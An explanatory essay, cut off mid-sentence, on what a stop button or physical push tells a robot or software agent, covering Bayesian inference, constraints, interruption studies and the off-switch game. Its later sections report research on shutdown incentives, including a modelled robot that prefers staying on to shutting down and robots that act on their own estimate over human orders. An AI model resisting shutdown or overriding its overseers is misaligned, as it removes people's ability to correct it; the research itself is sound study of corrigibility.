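# What a Stop Signal or a Physical Push Tells an Agent It Must Not Do

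## The possible meanings of a stop or a push

People who work beside robots or hand tasks to software agents sometimes have to interrupt them by pressing a button, calling out "stop", or pushing a moving arm somewhere else. An intervention is any human act that interrupts or overrides what an agent is doing. A stop signal is an intervention that halts the agent without showing what it should do instead. A physical correction is a push, pull or twist that changes a robot's motion during a task. Researchers in human-robot interaction and in reward learning (the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do) treat these acts as evidence of what the person wants, but the same act fits several different wishes.

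Suppose a kitchen robot is bringing coffee to a desk, and its arm carries the full mug over the keyboard of an open laptop. The person hits the stop button or pushes the arm aside. This example is adapted from a user study described in Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018), in which ten people supervised a robot arm. In one of the three tasks, the arm's planned path ran over a laptop until they pushed it into going around. The experimenters had decided the right answer in advance, but in a real kitchen nobody has, so the robot has to choose among at least four possible meanings of the stop or push.

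| Reading | What might lie behind the stop or push | What the robot would do the next day |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" | The person wants no mug above an open laptop under any circumstances | Keep every mug clear of every open laptop, and leave the coffee on the counter if no other route exists |
| "Not now" | The person was in the middle of a video call | Take the same path, provided there is no call |
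| "Not this way" | The person wants the coffee, but the arm was swinging the mug too fast | Bring the coffee more slowly, or by another route |
| "Unrelated" | An elbow caught the button, or the doorbell rang | Carry on exactly as before |

A robot that takes a stop or a push to mean "never" can behave for weeks like one that takes it to mean "not this way". Both may well go around the laptop while the way is clear, and they differ only when something blocks the detour. The effect of the signal also depends heavily on which behaviour the robot thinks it applies to. Here, that behaviour is crossing over the laptop. If the robot thought it was bringing coffee to the desk, a "never" would make it stop bringing the coffee at all.

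People interrupt software agents for similarly varied reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the common reasons behind a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software on request. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which mostly meant that the agent should do the task differently. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. In another 7%, users already had enough help, in 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed their requirements halfway. The last three groups, 19% of interruptions, don't point to a fault in what the agent had done. None of the categories is explicitly a prohibition, though some of the corrections surely contain one. The percentages are rough because Claude assigned the labels.

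### Halting now and learning for later

A stop raises the questions of what the robot must do now and what it should conclude for the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes a distinction that helps here. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, gives people a reason to believe something, while a practical authority gives them a reason to act. Most theorists add that a legitimate directive is a content-independent reason, meaning that its force comes from who issued it, whatever it orders. The entry is about states and citizens, but the distinction also applies reasonably well to a robot in a kitchen.

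A robot can treat a stop as a command, halting because the person told it to, without knowing why. All four readings, including the accidental press, call for the same halt, and safety rules for emergency-stop buttons work on much the same basis. The stop is also evidence of what the person wants, and the four readings differ on what that is, so a robot can halt within milliseconds and still draw the wrong conclusion.

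Even a command may not deserve automatic obedience. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence about preferences and then does what it estimates the person would like best. They suggest that a self-driving car should yield when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In their model, a robot with a correct picture of the human does at least as well on average by acting on its best estimate as by obeying, and blind obedience is optimal only when the human never errs. But if the robot's picture leaves out something the person cares about, obeying can be the better policy, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience for now.

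Their car example also involves more than a halt, since it gives a child control of a moving vehicle. An arm that freezes above a desk usually delays its owner by only a few seconds. The off-switch game, a mathematical model of whether a robot gains anything by letting a person shut it down, deals with cases where a halt has worse consequences. For the mug, then, it is sensible for the arm to obey first and work out what the person meant afterwards.

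Only the interpretation is ambiguous in the sense that matters here. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three problems. Uncertainty is missing knowledge, as when the robot cannot see whether the mug is full. Vagueness is a blurred boundary, as when it is unclear whether a mug two centimetres outside the edge of the laptop counts as "over" it. Ambiguity means two or more distinct interpretations, such as "never" and "not now". A linguist might object that a stop button is not strictly ambiguous, because it means "halt" and leaves the reason open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with three sisters who announces a visit to "one of my sisters", a phrase that has a single clear meaning but leaves a detail open. Roboticists use the looser sense of ambiguity,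 and the robot's problem is the same under either definition.

### How a robot represents what someone wants

Learning from a stop requires a way to write down what the person might want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard vocabulary. At each moment the robot is in a state (where its joints are, where the mug is) and takes an action. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, here the sweep from counter to desk. A policy is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. A reward function scores what the robot does, and the scores along a trajectory add up to its total.

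The score usually rests on features, which are measurable properties of the trajectory such as its length, the tilt of the mug or its distance from the laptop. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, write the task reward as a weighted sum: multiply each feature by a weight, then add. The person knows the weights, at least implicitly, and the robot does not. A two-feature version for the mug, with invented numbers, might be

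reward = −(seconds taken) − *w* × (seconds above the laptop).

Suppose the direct path takes 6 seconds, 2 of them above the laptop, and the detour takes 9. The direct path scores −6 − 2*w* and the detour scores −9, so the robot should take the direct path if *w* is below 1.5 and the detour if it is above 1.5. The robot learns from the stop by revising its estimate of *w*.

Losey and colleagues have the robot infer a reward function from the user's correction, rather than just patch its policy with "turn left at this point", because a reward function generalises. A robot whose user has pulled it closer to one table will also pass closer to the next. This is useful if the user cares about tables in general, but a nuisance if they only cared about the first one.

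The revision follows Bayes' rule. The robot starts with a prior belief, the probability it assigns to each hypothesis before the signal. It multiplies each probability by how likely the signal would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior belief. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot begins 80% sure that the person has no objection to the crossing and splits the remaining 20% into "never" (5%), "not now" (5%) and "not this way" (10%). A person who objects presses stop 60% of the time, and one who doesn't object presses it 5% of the time, by accident or because of the doorbell. After the press, the chance that the person objected rises from 20% to 75%. "Never" rises from 5% to about 19%, and "not this way" from 10% to about 38%.

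These assumptions make the button press equally likely under all three objections, so the press doesn't change their probabilities relative to one another. "Not this way" is still twice as probable as "never", as the robot believed before the stop. The press does change the robot's overall judgement from "probably fine" to "probably not fine".

Many robots skip this step. Under impedance control, the most common way of handling contact with people, the arm gives way like a spring when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go. In the terms of Losey and colleagues, such a robot treats the push as a disturbance, equally likely whatever the person wants, so it doesn't update its belief about what they want. Designers who use this method have in effect chosen the "unrelated" reading for every push in advance. That reading is right for a stray elbow, but in the laptop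 case it means the person must hold the arm away for as long as the danger lasts and do it again the next morning.

### Prohibitions, costs and scope

The weight *w* above is a penalty, so the robot will accept it whenever the alternative scores worse. Set *w* to 5. The direct path now scores −16 and the detour −9, so the robot goes around. The next day a chair narrows the gap and the detour takes 20 seconds. The detour now scores −20, so the robot carries the mug over the laptop again. Even with *w* at 50, the robot will cross once the detour takes longer than 106 seconds.

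A constraint, by contrast, sets a limit, here zero seconds above the laptop, and rules out every path that breaks it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that in machine learning generally, a solution that violates a constraint is inadmissible however well it scores otherwise. A penalty coefficient sets a trade-off rather than a limit, so the resulting level of compliance is a by-product. If "never" is the right reading, the robot needs a constraint. Ramirez and colleagues accept, though, that penalties may suit soft preferences better. Someone who merely dislikes having an arm swing past their screen has such a preference, and would probably be annoyed to go without coffee because of it.

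A single stop cannot show which of the two the person has in mind, because a person with *w* = 5 and a person with an absolute rule both have reason to object to the crossing when a 9-second detour is available. Researchers who infer rules from watching experts face the same problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, and that most methods get around this by assuming the reward is already known. It also describes soft constraints, which cap the average cost over many trips. A robot under a soft constraint could carry a mug over the laptop if it did so rarely enough.

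A rule's strictness is separate from its scope, which is the range of situations it covers. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a highway, where the gap a driver must keep depends on speed, traffic and weather. "No mugs over the laptop during a call" likewise depends on the situation. It is absolute during the call but doesn't apply afterwards, so it is a "not now" in the form of a constraint.

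A prohibition covers many situations, but a signal arrives in only one of them. Suppose five things might matter: whether the mug is full, whether it has a lid, whether the laptop is on, whether the person is in the room, and whether a call is in progress. These yes-or-no facts make 32 combinations, and the stop occurred in one. "Never" covers all 32, so the robot needs another source of information about the other 31.

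Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) encountered this in almost the same scene in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. They wanted a simulated robot to avoid a laptop when carrying an open cup and to ignore it when carrying a closed one. They supplied example motions with the open cup and an equal number of "no preference" motions with the closed cup. An older method, which had no information about whether the cup was open, learned the same rule for both. The models that represented the scene as a network of related objects came close to zero error on the closed cup. So a robot can learn the narrower rule, but it needed a way to represent whether the cup was closed and examples with both cups. Ngui and colleagues generated those examples themselves, and ordinary users might not think to provide the closed-cup ones.

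Even a push that does signal a prohibition may apply only briefly. In *Robots Learning to Say 'No'*, Förster, Saunders and colleagues (2018) asked people to teach object names to a child-like humanoid robot. During the first three sessions, of about five minutes each, two or three of the five objects carried a mark that meant "forbidden". Participants were told to push the robot's arm back if it reached for a marked object, so the meaning of the push was clear. But the marks moved to different objects between sessions, and in the last two sessions the robot was allowed to touch everything. A robot that had concluded from an early push that it must never touch a particular object would have been wrong by the fourth session at the latest.

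### What a push adds

A person who presses the stop button rejects the robot's current course but doesn't show it whether to go left, slow down, wait or give up. A person who pushes the arm also shows the robot an alternative, by moving the arm to a new position. Losey and colleagues bend the robot's planned path around the point of contact and treat the bent path as the one the person would have preferred. The robot can then compare the features of the two paths and shift its weights towards the bent path.

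People are not very good at this kind of demonstration, however. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and took over when they thought it necessary. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, which suggests they could tell fairly well when something was wrong. But their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, measured by how well the task could go from that point on. Pushing a real arm may be easier or harder than taking over remotely, but there is little reason to expect a hurried shove to be precise.

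A push also changes things the person wasn't thinking about. Losey and colleagues point out that someone who presses a robot's arm down to bring the coffee closer to the table may also tilt the mug. A robot that learned from every change would treat the tilt as a preference. In the laptop example, Ngui and colleagues observe that dragging the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The person could have wanted any of these changes, so a robot can fit the correction perfectly and still learn to avoid table edges instead of the laptop.

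## What people mean when they stop a robot

The robot in the mug example started from invented probabilities, such as 5% for "never" and 10% for "not this way". Observed frequencies would be better. Researchers have recorded people interrupting robots in several different tasks. The recordings show what people were doing when they said "stop", held back the robot's arm or took over the controls, although nobody set out to measure how often a stop is a prohibition.

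### "Stop" as an everyday instruction

*Making Sense of Stop* (2021) comes closest to counting what people mean when they tell a robot to stop. It classifies 132 uses of the word from 208 conversations between a person and a robot, all from a collection called SCOUT. *SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) describes how 93 participants, each in the role of "commander", gave spoken instructions to a small wheeled robot in a building they had never seen. Their tasks included counting doorways and looking for shovels and shoes. They couldn't steer the robot or watch it live. They had a map that grew as the robot's laser scanner detected walls, still photographs on request, and text messages from the robot. Nobody told them what the robot could understand.

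The researchers used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which hidden experimenters do the machine's work while the participant believes it is autonomous. One "wizard" listened to the commander, wrote the robot's replies and passed simplified instructions to a second wizard, who drove the robot with a joystick. In the last of four experiments, software replaced the first wizard. A Wizard-of-Oz design lets researchers find out how people would talk to a capable robot before anyone has built one.

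*Making Sense of Stop* begins by distinguishing several meanings of "stop". In its plainest sense it is the opposite of "go", and the robot should bring its speed to zero. It can also mean "pause", as on a crossing guard's sign, where everyone expects the traffic to move again. It can mean "terminate what you are doing", even if that isn't moving, so a person can tell someone to stop stopping. Or it can mean "refrain from a habit", as in "stop kicking my chair". Only this last sense resembles a prohibition, because it covers future kicks as well as the present one. Traum's lecture slides, *Multifloor Dialogue Structure* (2022), use the same conversations and give a similar list, in which the final item is called "cancel future action".

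A transcript rarely shows which sense a speaker meant, so the researchers coded what they could observe. They recorded when the commander said "stop" and whether there was evidence of repair, the linguists' term for fixing something that has gone wrong in a conversation. They counted it as evidence if the robot had failed to carry out the instruction or if the commander reworked that instruction in their next words.

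| When the commander said "stop" | Uses | Uses with evidence of repair |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 38 | 0 |
| While commander and robot were still settling what the instruction meant | 9 | 7 |
| While the robot was carrying it out | 71 | 12 |
| After the robot had finished | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 132 | 19 |

So 113 of the 132 uses showed no evidence of repair. That total doesn't help a robot much in interpreting an interruption, because nearly half of the uses weren't interruptions. In the 38 uses in the first row, people told the robot in advance where to end up, for example at a wall or in front of an orange object. In most of the seven repairs in the second row, people were answering the robot's question about how far to go by telling it to continue until told to stop. The relevant uses are the 71 in the third row, which interrupted the robot at work. Of these, 59 (83%)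 came with no sign that anything was wrong, and 12 (17%) came with some.

In the 59 cases, the commander usually seems to have wanted to do something else. One commander asked for a full turn with a photograph every 45 degrees, noticed a red bucket in one of the pictures, said "stop", and sent the robot to the bucket. Nothing was wrong with the turn, which had already produced what the commander needed. Of the four readings, "unrelated" fits best, and a robot that responded by marking down turns and photographs would be penalising actions that had worked.

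The 12 stops with evidence of repair are closer to "not this way", but the robot wasn't always at fault. A commander may say "right", watch the robot turn right, and realise that they meant "left". In another case, a commander hesitantly ordered the robot five feet straight ahead, stopped it after about four because there was no room for more, and then asked for five feet to the east. A robot could learn from this that the space was tight, but hardly that it should avoid going straight.

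Commanders also had other ways to correct misunderstandings. Traum reports that 11% of the 2,230 "transaction units" in 60 annotated SCOUT dialogues contained a repair, or roughly 245. A transaction unit is one instruction and all the talk needed to carry it out. In *Making Sense of Stop*, an interrupting "stop" led to a repair in only 12 of 208 conversations. The two sets of dialogues aren't the same and the definitions differ a little, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people resolve most misunderstandings by answering questions or rephrasing. A robot therefore shouldn't treat the absence of a "stop" as approval.

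### How far to trust the 83%

The counts are rough, as the researchers acknowledge, because when they found no overt sign of trouble, they assumed that the commander simply wanted the robot to halt. A commander who silently gave up on a manoeuvre that was going badly and tried something else would therefore count among the 59. This may have happened fairly often, since *Making Sense of Stop* cites earlier Wizard-of-Oz studies in which human operators tended to move on without signalling that they had failed to understand. So 17% is probably closer to a minimum for complaints than a best estimate.

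A stop can also be mistaken for a correction. In one of Traum's transcripts, a commander tells the robot to turn 45 degrees and continue to the second doorway. Ten seconds after the robot reports that it is under way, the commander says "robot stop", then requests a photograph. The annotation labels the stop a correction, but the commander may just as easily have seen something to photograph.

In the same transcript, the first wizard took eight seconds to relay a stop to the second, and a slow robot can finish a short move in that time. This delay may be the only reason some of the 14 stops came after the robot had finished. Others look like a commander confirming that the robot had ended up in the right place.

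The bigger limitation is the task, which gave people little to be alarmed about. The robot moved slowly, taking between five seconds and a minute over each instruction, and the commander was nowhere near it. In 218 of SCOUT's 278 dialogues the robot and the building were both simulations, so at least 148 of the 208 conversations in the count had no physical robot that could damage anything. People interrupted only roughly once an hour, with 71 interruptions across 208 conversations of about 20 minutes each. Lukin and colleagues warn that the vocabulary may be representative only of the search task.

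Finally, the classification has no category for the "refrain" sense. The researchers list refraining from a repeated action among the things a robot might have to do after hearing "stop", but they didn't count how often a commander wanted it. If a commander did mean "stop doing that, and don't do it again", the case was counted as a halt or a repair, so we can't tell how often "stop" meant "never" in SCOUT.

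### Forbidding a robot to touch things

SCOUT's commanders had no particular reason to forbid anything, but Förster and colleagues gave their participants a reason by telling them to push an iCub robot's arm away from marked objects. The researchers wanted to test an idea of the psychoanalyst René Spitz about how toddlers learn the word "no". According to Spitz, a child feels frustrated when a parent forbids something, comes to associate the word with that frustration, and later uses it to refuse things.

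The ten participants knew the robot as Deechee and taught it as though it were a two-year-old. Its software represented mood as a single number, which each object on the table raised, lowered or left unchanged. The robot smiled and reached for objects that raised the number, and frowned and turned away from objects that lowered it. The experimenters arranged the marks so that at least one object the robot would reach for was always forbidden. If a participant blocked its arm, the number went negative at once and the robot frowned.

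Over the five sessions, participants produced 946 negative utterances. Of these, 200 were prohibitions against what the robot was doing at that moment, such as "No, you can't touch that". Another 65 expressed general rules less tied to the moment. Three participants produced 55 of those 65, and three others produced none.

About three-quarters of the prohibitive remarks concerned the present moment. Yet nearly all of them enforced the same kind of rule, that a marked object was off limits for the whole session. A robot that took the wording literally would have understood "not now" and reached for the object again ten seconds later. People enforcing a standing rule don't usually recite it. They object to the violation in front of them, and the listener has to work out how far the objection extends. Participants in this experiment had little reason to mention the rest of the session to a robot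 that was about to grab a box.

### Saying "no" without a push

The experimenters had shown everyone where to hold the robot's arm and expected them to say "no" while pushing. That happened in only 18% of cases. In 12% the push followed the words, in 46% there was no push at all, and the rest overlapped in other ways. The 46% may be too high, because the table behind it contains 312 utterances but the total is 265 elsewhere in the paper. If the extra 47 all belong to the no-push group, its share is about 36%. Even then, a robot that treated only physical contact as prohibition would have missed more than a third of the prohibitions.

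Participants often held the forbidden object out of reach instead of pushing the robot. Förster and colleagues suspect that some were reluctant to touch it. They also searched YouTube for home videos and found that some parents stopped a child with words alone, while others quickly followed the words with a restraining hand. They treat this evidence as anecdotal. It makes sense that a warning often comes without a push, since people give warnings partly to avoid having to push.

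This caused trouble for the robot because of how it learned words. After each session, software picked out the most strongly stressed word in each of the participant's utterances and stored it with a record of the robot's state while the person was speaking, including what the robot was doing, which object was involved and the mood number. In the next session, the robot compared its current state with the stored ones and spoke the word that matched best. Because the robot learned from co-occurrence, whatever was going on when a person said a word became, in effect, the word's meaning.

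The robot reached only for objects that raised its mood. If a participant said "no" and pushed at the same time, the robot stored "no" with a negative mood, as Spitz's idea requires. If the participant said "no" and lifted the object away, the robot stored "no" with a positive mood, because nothing had touched its arm. A warning followed by a push had the same effect, because the word was over before the mood changed. The teacher has to say the word at roughly the moment when the thing it refers to is present, a requirement that Förster and colleagues call the simultaneity constraint.

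*Robots That Say "No"* (Förster, Saunders and Nehaniv, 2018) reports an earlier experiment with the same robot but no forbidden objects, so people's negative remarks were mostly about its apparent feelings, such as "you don't like it?". The robot's mood was in fact negative during about two-thirds of those remarks about its feelings. Coders later judged whether the robot's own uses of "no" and similar words suited the conversation. They accepted between 65% and 70% in the experiment without prohibitions and about 30% in the one with them, so adding several hundred clear, emphatic prohibitions had made the robot worse at using "no". The coders agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large.

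The same thing could happen to a robot that learns from a stop button. It may link the press to whatever it was doing at the time, such as moving smoothly towards the desk with a full mug. Förster and colleagues think a learner would do better if it represented its goals and noticed when a person was preventing it from reaching them. A box held out of reach would then count as a refusal, just as a blocked arm does. They suggest reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from how well its actions turn out, but did not build that version.

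### Taking over when progress stalls

The participants in *Q-OIL* had no forbidden objects either. Their job was to help a simulated arm learn to lift and place things. The evidence that they took over when it stalled matters because many models of human intervention assume people step in for other reasons.

People took over when the robot had made no progress for a while, rather than in response to a single bad action, as is usually assumed. To test that assumption, the researchers first trained a separate controller to do each task well. This gave them a value function, *V*, which estimates how close a state is to success, and a similar score for individual actions. They then compared moments when people took over with moments when they didn't. The robot's actions were about equally good in both, so the action a person interrupted may have been perfectly good. But *V* had usually been flat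 or falling for a while before a takeover.

The researchers turned this into a simple rule. Look back *k* steps and calculate

progress = *V*(state now) − *V*(state *k* steps ago).

Under this rule, a person intervenes with one probability when progress is below some threshold and with another probability otherwise. On held-out recordings, the rule identified 61% of the moments when people were intervening, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad actions and 8% for random guessing at the right overall rate.

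The rule also raised many false alarms. Only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions, compared with 11% for the bad-action rule and 8% for guessing. A stall therefore roughly doubles the chance that a person is intervening, but people still leave a stalled robot alone most of the time. The participants' instructions may also partly explain the finding. *Q-OIL* describes participants as stepping in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow, and the researchers may have asked them to do so. People with a robot in their own kitchen might intervene for a wider range of reasons.

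When a person takes over from a stalled robot, they are fairly clearly objecting to how it is doing the task. They want the can in the bin as much as the robot's designers do, but doubt that the robot will get it there. It would be odd to conclude that the robot should never approach the can, or even that it should avoid the exact position where it stalled.

A takeover also doesn't reliably show the robot a better way to act. People's corrections were better than the robot's own action only somewhat more than half the time. Taking over halfway through somebody else's movement is harder than starting from scratch. In the same recordings, the actions people took during interventions implied, on average, about 3.2 times as many steps to finish as the best available action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary human demonstrations of the tasks. In 30% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from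 success than when the person took control.

Some of these corrections may reflect a difference in method. An object can often be grasped from either side, and a supervisor who would go left may steer the arm left without realising that the robot had learned to go right. After training, the robot generally preferred different actions from the ones people had shown it, and by the researchers' measure its own were at least as good. A correction can therefore mean that the supervisor would have done the task differently, which is a much weaker complaint than that the robot was doing it wrong. It may still be worth respecting in someone's home, where the owner should have some say in how the robot does a job.

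### A starting guess for "never"

Combining these studies would not give a useful base rate, because their designs largely determined their results. The SCOUT and *Q-OIL* tasks gave people nothing to prohibit, and the iCub experiment gave them a prohibition in the instructions. An average of the three would mostly reflect how many researchers had chosen each kind of task.

SCOUT does support the narrower conclusion that when a slow robot is doing something harmless for a person who gives it one instruction after another, an interruption is usually not a complaint. Such a robot has good reason not to start by assuming that a stop means "never do this". The share of complaints doesn't carry over well to other settings. Repairs followed 17% of the interrupting stops in SCOUT, whereas about a third of the interruptions in Anthropic's Claude Code sample supplied missing context or a correction.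 Driving would be different again. A driver who switches off lane-keeping may be avoiding a lorry that the car has misjudged, or may only be leaving the motorway at the next exit, and nobody can tell which from a log that records only the takeover.

A small sample can also miss rare prohibitions. Suppose someone reviewed the 71 interruptions in SCOUT and found that none meant "never". If the true rate were *p*, the chance of finding none in 71 would be (1 − *p*)^71, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 4%. So the data would still be compatible with a rate as high as one prohibition in every 25 stops, or more than 70 a year for a household robot that people stop five times a day. The real uncertainty is larger, because several of the stops probably came from the same commander.

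In the mug example, the press raised the robot's belief in "never" from 5% to about 19%. A study that counts stops and reports what share were prohibitions estimates the belief after a press, because every case in it already includes a stop. If a designer used even an accurate share as the robot's prior, the robot would count the press twice when it applied Bayes' rule, and would end up too confident that it had done something wrong.

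The share of stops that are prohibitions can still serve as a starting point, to be adjusted using other evidence such as where the robot was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of all stops in a household are prohibitions, and that 80% of those happen when the arm is above something a spill would ruin, compared with 10% of other stops. Prohibiting stops are then eight times as likely as other stops to happen there. If someone stops the arm above a laptop, the odds that they mean "never" go from 2:98 to 16:98, and the probability rises from 2% to 14%. For a stop in the middle of an empty hallway, it falls below half a percent. These results depend as much on the eightfold ratio as on the 2%, and nobody has measured either.

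## What a shutdown reveals about reward

Recordings of people at work show how often a stop comes with a complaint, but a robot also needs a rule for inferring what the person wants from a particular stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides such a rule, in which the robot treats a press of the switch as evidence about how much the person values what it was about to do.

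### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action, such as carrying the mug over the laptop. The action is worth some amount *U* to the human. *U* is a utility, which here is the same sort of score as a reward, given to one action as a whole. The human knows *U* but can't simply write it down for the robot. The robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values, and it wants the human to end up with as much utility as possible. It moves first and has three options:

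- act at once without consulting the human, which yields *U*;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- announce the action and wait, after which the human either lets it go ahead (*U*) or switches it off (0).

In the simplest version, the human is rational in the narrow sense that she lets the robot proceed when *U* is zero or more and switches it off when *U* is negative. A robot that waits therefore gets every positive *U*, and 0 in place of every negative one. If it acted at once, it would get the negative values too, and if it switched itself off, it would always get 0. Waiting, or "deferring", is never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. This is the main theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

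Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, her utility from the booking is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from the 40% of cases in which she says no and Rob avoids an average loss of 20.

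That 8 is the value of the information in Alice's answer. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free information before it decides, as long as it is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard their argument as exactly analogous, since the human's decision gives the robot information about the sign of *U*.

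For a robot learning from the stop, the size of the update matters more than the 8. Before asking, Rob estimates the booking's worth at +10. After a "no", the estimate falls to −20 because Rob has ruled out every positive value. If lightning cut the power, it would also prevent the booking, but Rob's estimate would stay at +10 because lightning strikes good and bad plans equally often. *The Veto Variable* (2026) states that being switched off is evidence that continuing was bad by the agent's own standards. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether an agent has reason to accept the shutdown, and says the answer depends on the circumstances.

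Even if Alice is perfectly rational, Rob learns only the sign of *U*, because she says no in the same way to a hotel worth −1 and to one worth −40. She is also choosing between only two trajectories, one with the booking and one where nothing happens, so Rob can't learn from her "no" what she would think of a cheaper hotel.

### From one occasion to the next

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a single decision and leave repeated play for later work. After the human presses the off switch, the kitchen robot knows that *U* was negative for this mug this morning. Nothing in the game connects that value with tomorrow's mug, so the press is equally consistent with "never" and "not now".

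Models with many rounds mostly assume that what the human wants doesn't change. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) imagine a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one always worth −1 to the human and the other always worth +1. The robot proposes the bad action in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that this action won't be worth taking in any of the other 99 rounds. Milli and colleagues give their robot a series of orders in changing situations, all reflecting one fixed set of reward weights. In both models, anything the robot learns about the human's wishes therefore stays true.

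Freedman and Gleave also noticed that the human needs more than two answers when there is a next round. Their robot would rather stay on and propose the other action than shut down, so they let the human say "wait" as well. "Wait" rejects the proposed action, while a shutdown implies that she sees nothing else worth waiting for. A kitchen robot with a single red button can't tell from a press which of these she means.

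A small extension of the game makes room for reasons that do expire. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any of these papers. Split the utility into two parts:

*U* = *L* + *O*

*L* is the lasting part, which stays the same every time the robot performs this action. It might reflect how the person feels in general about liquids near electronics. *O* changes with the occasion, depending on circumstances such as a video call or a borrowed laptop. The two parts are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (bell curve) with mean zero, so before any signal the robot assigns equal probability to the action being wanted or unwanted. The human is still rational, and the robot observes only whether she stops it.

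Suppose first that the two parts have equal variance, so that lasting and passing reasons typically matter about equally. The human stops the robot when *L* + *O* is below zero, or equivalently when *O* is below −*L*. Because the bell curve is symmetric, −*L* has the same distribution as *O*. We can picture −*L* as a bar set once at a random height and each occasion as a fresh draw from the same distribution, with the human pressing stop whenever the draw lands below the bar.

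For *k* stops in a row, the bar has to be higher than all *k* fresh draws. That makes *k* + 1 random heights, each equally likely to be the highest, so the probability of *k* straight stops is 1/(*k* + 1). By the same argument, the probability of *k* + 1 straight stops is 1/(*k* + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the action will be unwanted next time, after *k* stops and no passes:

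(*k* + 1) / (*k* + 2)

One stop raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second raises it to 3/4. Reaching 99% takes 98 stops in a row. If the person has sometimes let the action pass, the formula becomes (stops + 1) / (stops + passes + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. One stop and one pass therefore leave the probability at 1/2.

For other mixtures, let *ρ* be the lasting part's share of the total variance, which is also the correlation between the action's utility on one occasion and on another. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives Sheppard's theorem, which puts the chance that two such quantities both fall on a given side of zero at 1/4 + arcsin(*ρ*)/2π. Dividing by 1/2, the chance of the first stop, gives the chance that the action's utility falls on the same side on the next occasion, 1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/π. A three-variable version of the theorem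 covers two stops. For longer runs, *A remark on quadrant normal probabilities in high dimensions* (Rinott and Rotar, 2001) gives an integral that reduces to 1/(*k* + 1) when *ρ* is 1/2, as it should.

| Lasting share of the variance (*ρ*) | Chance the action is unwanted next time, after one stop | After two stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 90% | 86% | 92% |
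| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the robot takes one stop to mean "never". In the top row, it takes the stop to mean "not now", learning that the action was unwanted today but nothing about later. The human stopped the robot in every row for the same reason, that *U* was negative, so the prior rather than the signal sets the scope of the lesson. In effect, the robot attributes the stop to *L* and *O* in proportion to their variances, which it had to choose before anyone touched the button.

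The prior mean also matters. A mean of zero implies that half of the robot's actions are unwanted, so the robot would not be very useful. Suppose instead that the action is unwanted only 5% of the time, with the variance still split equally. One stop then raises the chance that the action will be unwanted next time to about 24%, so the robot would usually be right to try again. Even if 90% of the variance is lasting, the chance is about 64%. A robot that mostly does what people want should therefore give up an action only if it strongly believes that the reasons for stops are lasting, or after several stops.

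The assumption that each occasion is entirely independent of earlier ones is also too strong. Two trips to the desk ten minutes apart may fall within the same video call and so share most of *O*. On the second trip, the robot should treat the call as if it were a lasting condition. "Next time" in the table is better read as "on some later, unconnected occasion".

A robot could perhaps learn the right value of *ρ* over months by counting its stops. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) gives bounds which imply that, when the lasting share *ρ* is above one half, the probability of *n* straight stops shrinks roughly as *n* to the power 1 − 1/*ρ*. If the lasting share is 90%, doubling the length of a long run makes it only about 7% less probable, whereas at 50% doubling makes it about half as probable. Long unbroken runs are therefore evidence of lasting reasons.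 But a single stop has probability 1/2 under every value of *ρ* in the table, so the robot can't learn anything about *ρ* from the first stop.

### People who press by mistake

The discussion so far has assumed that the human is never wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop that assumption with the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The toddler might well press a big red button, but the car would learn very little about its driving from that.

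They model imperfect judgement with a standard formula, in which the human lets the action go ahead with probability

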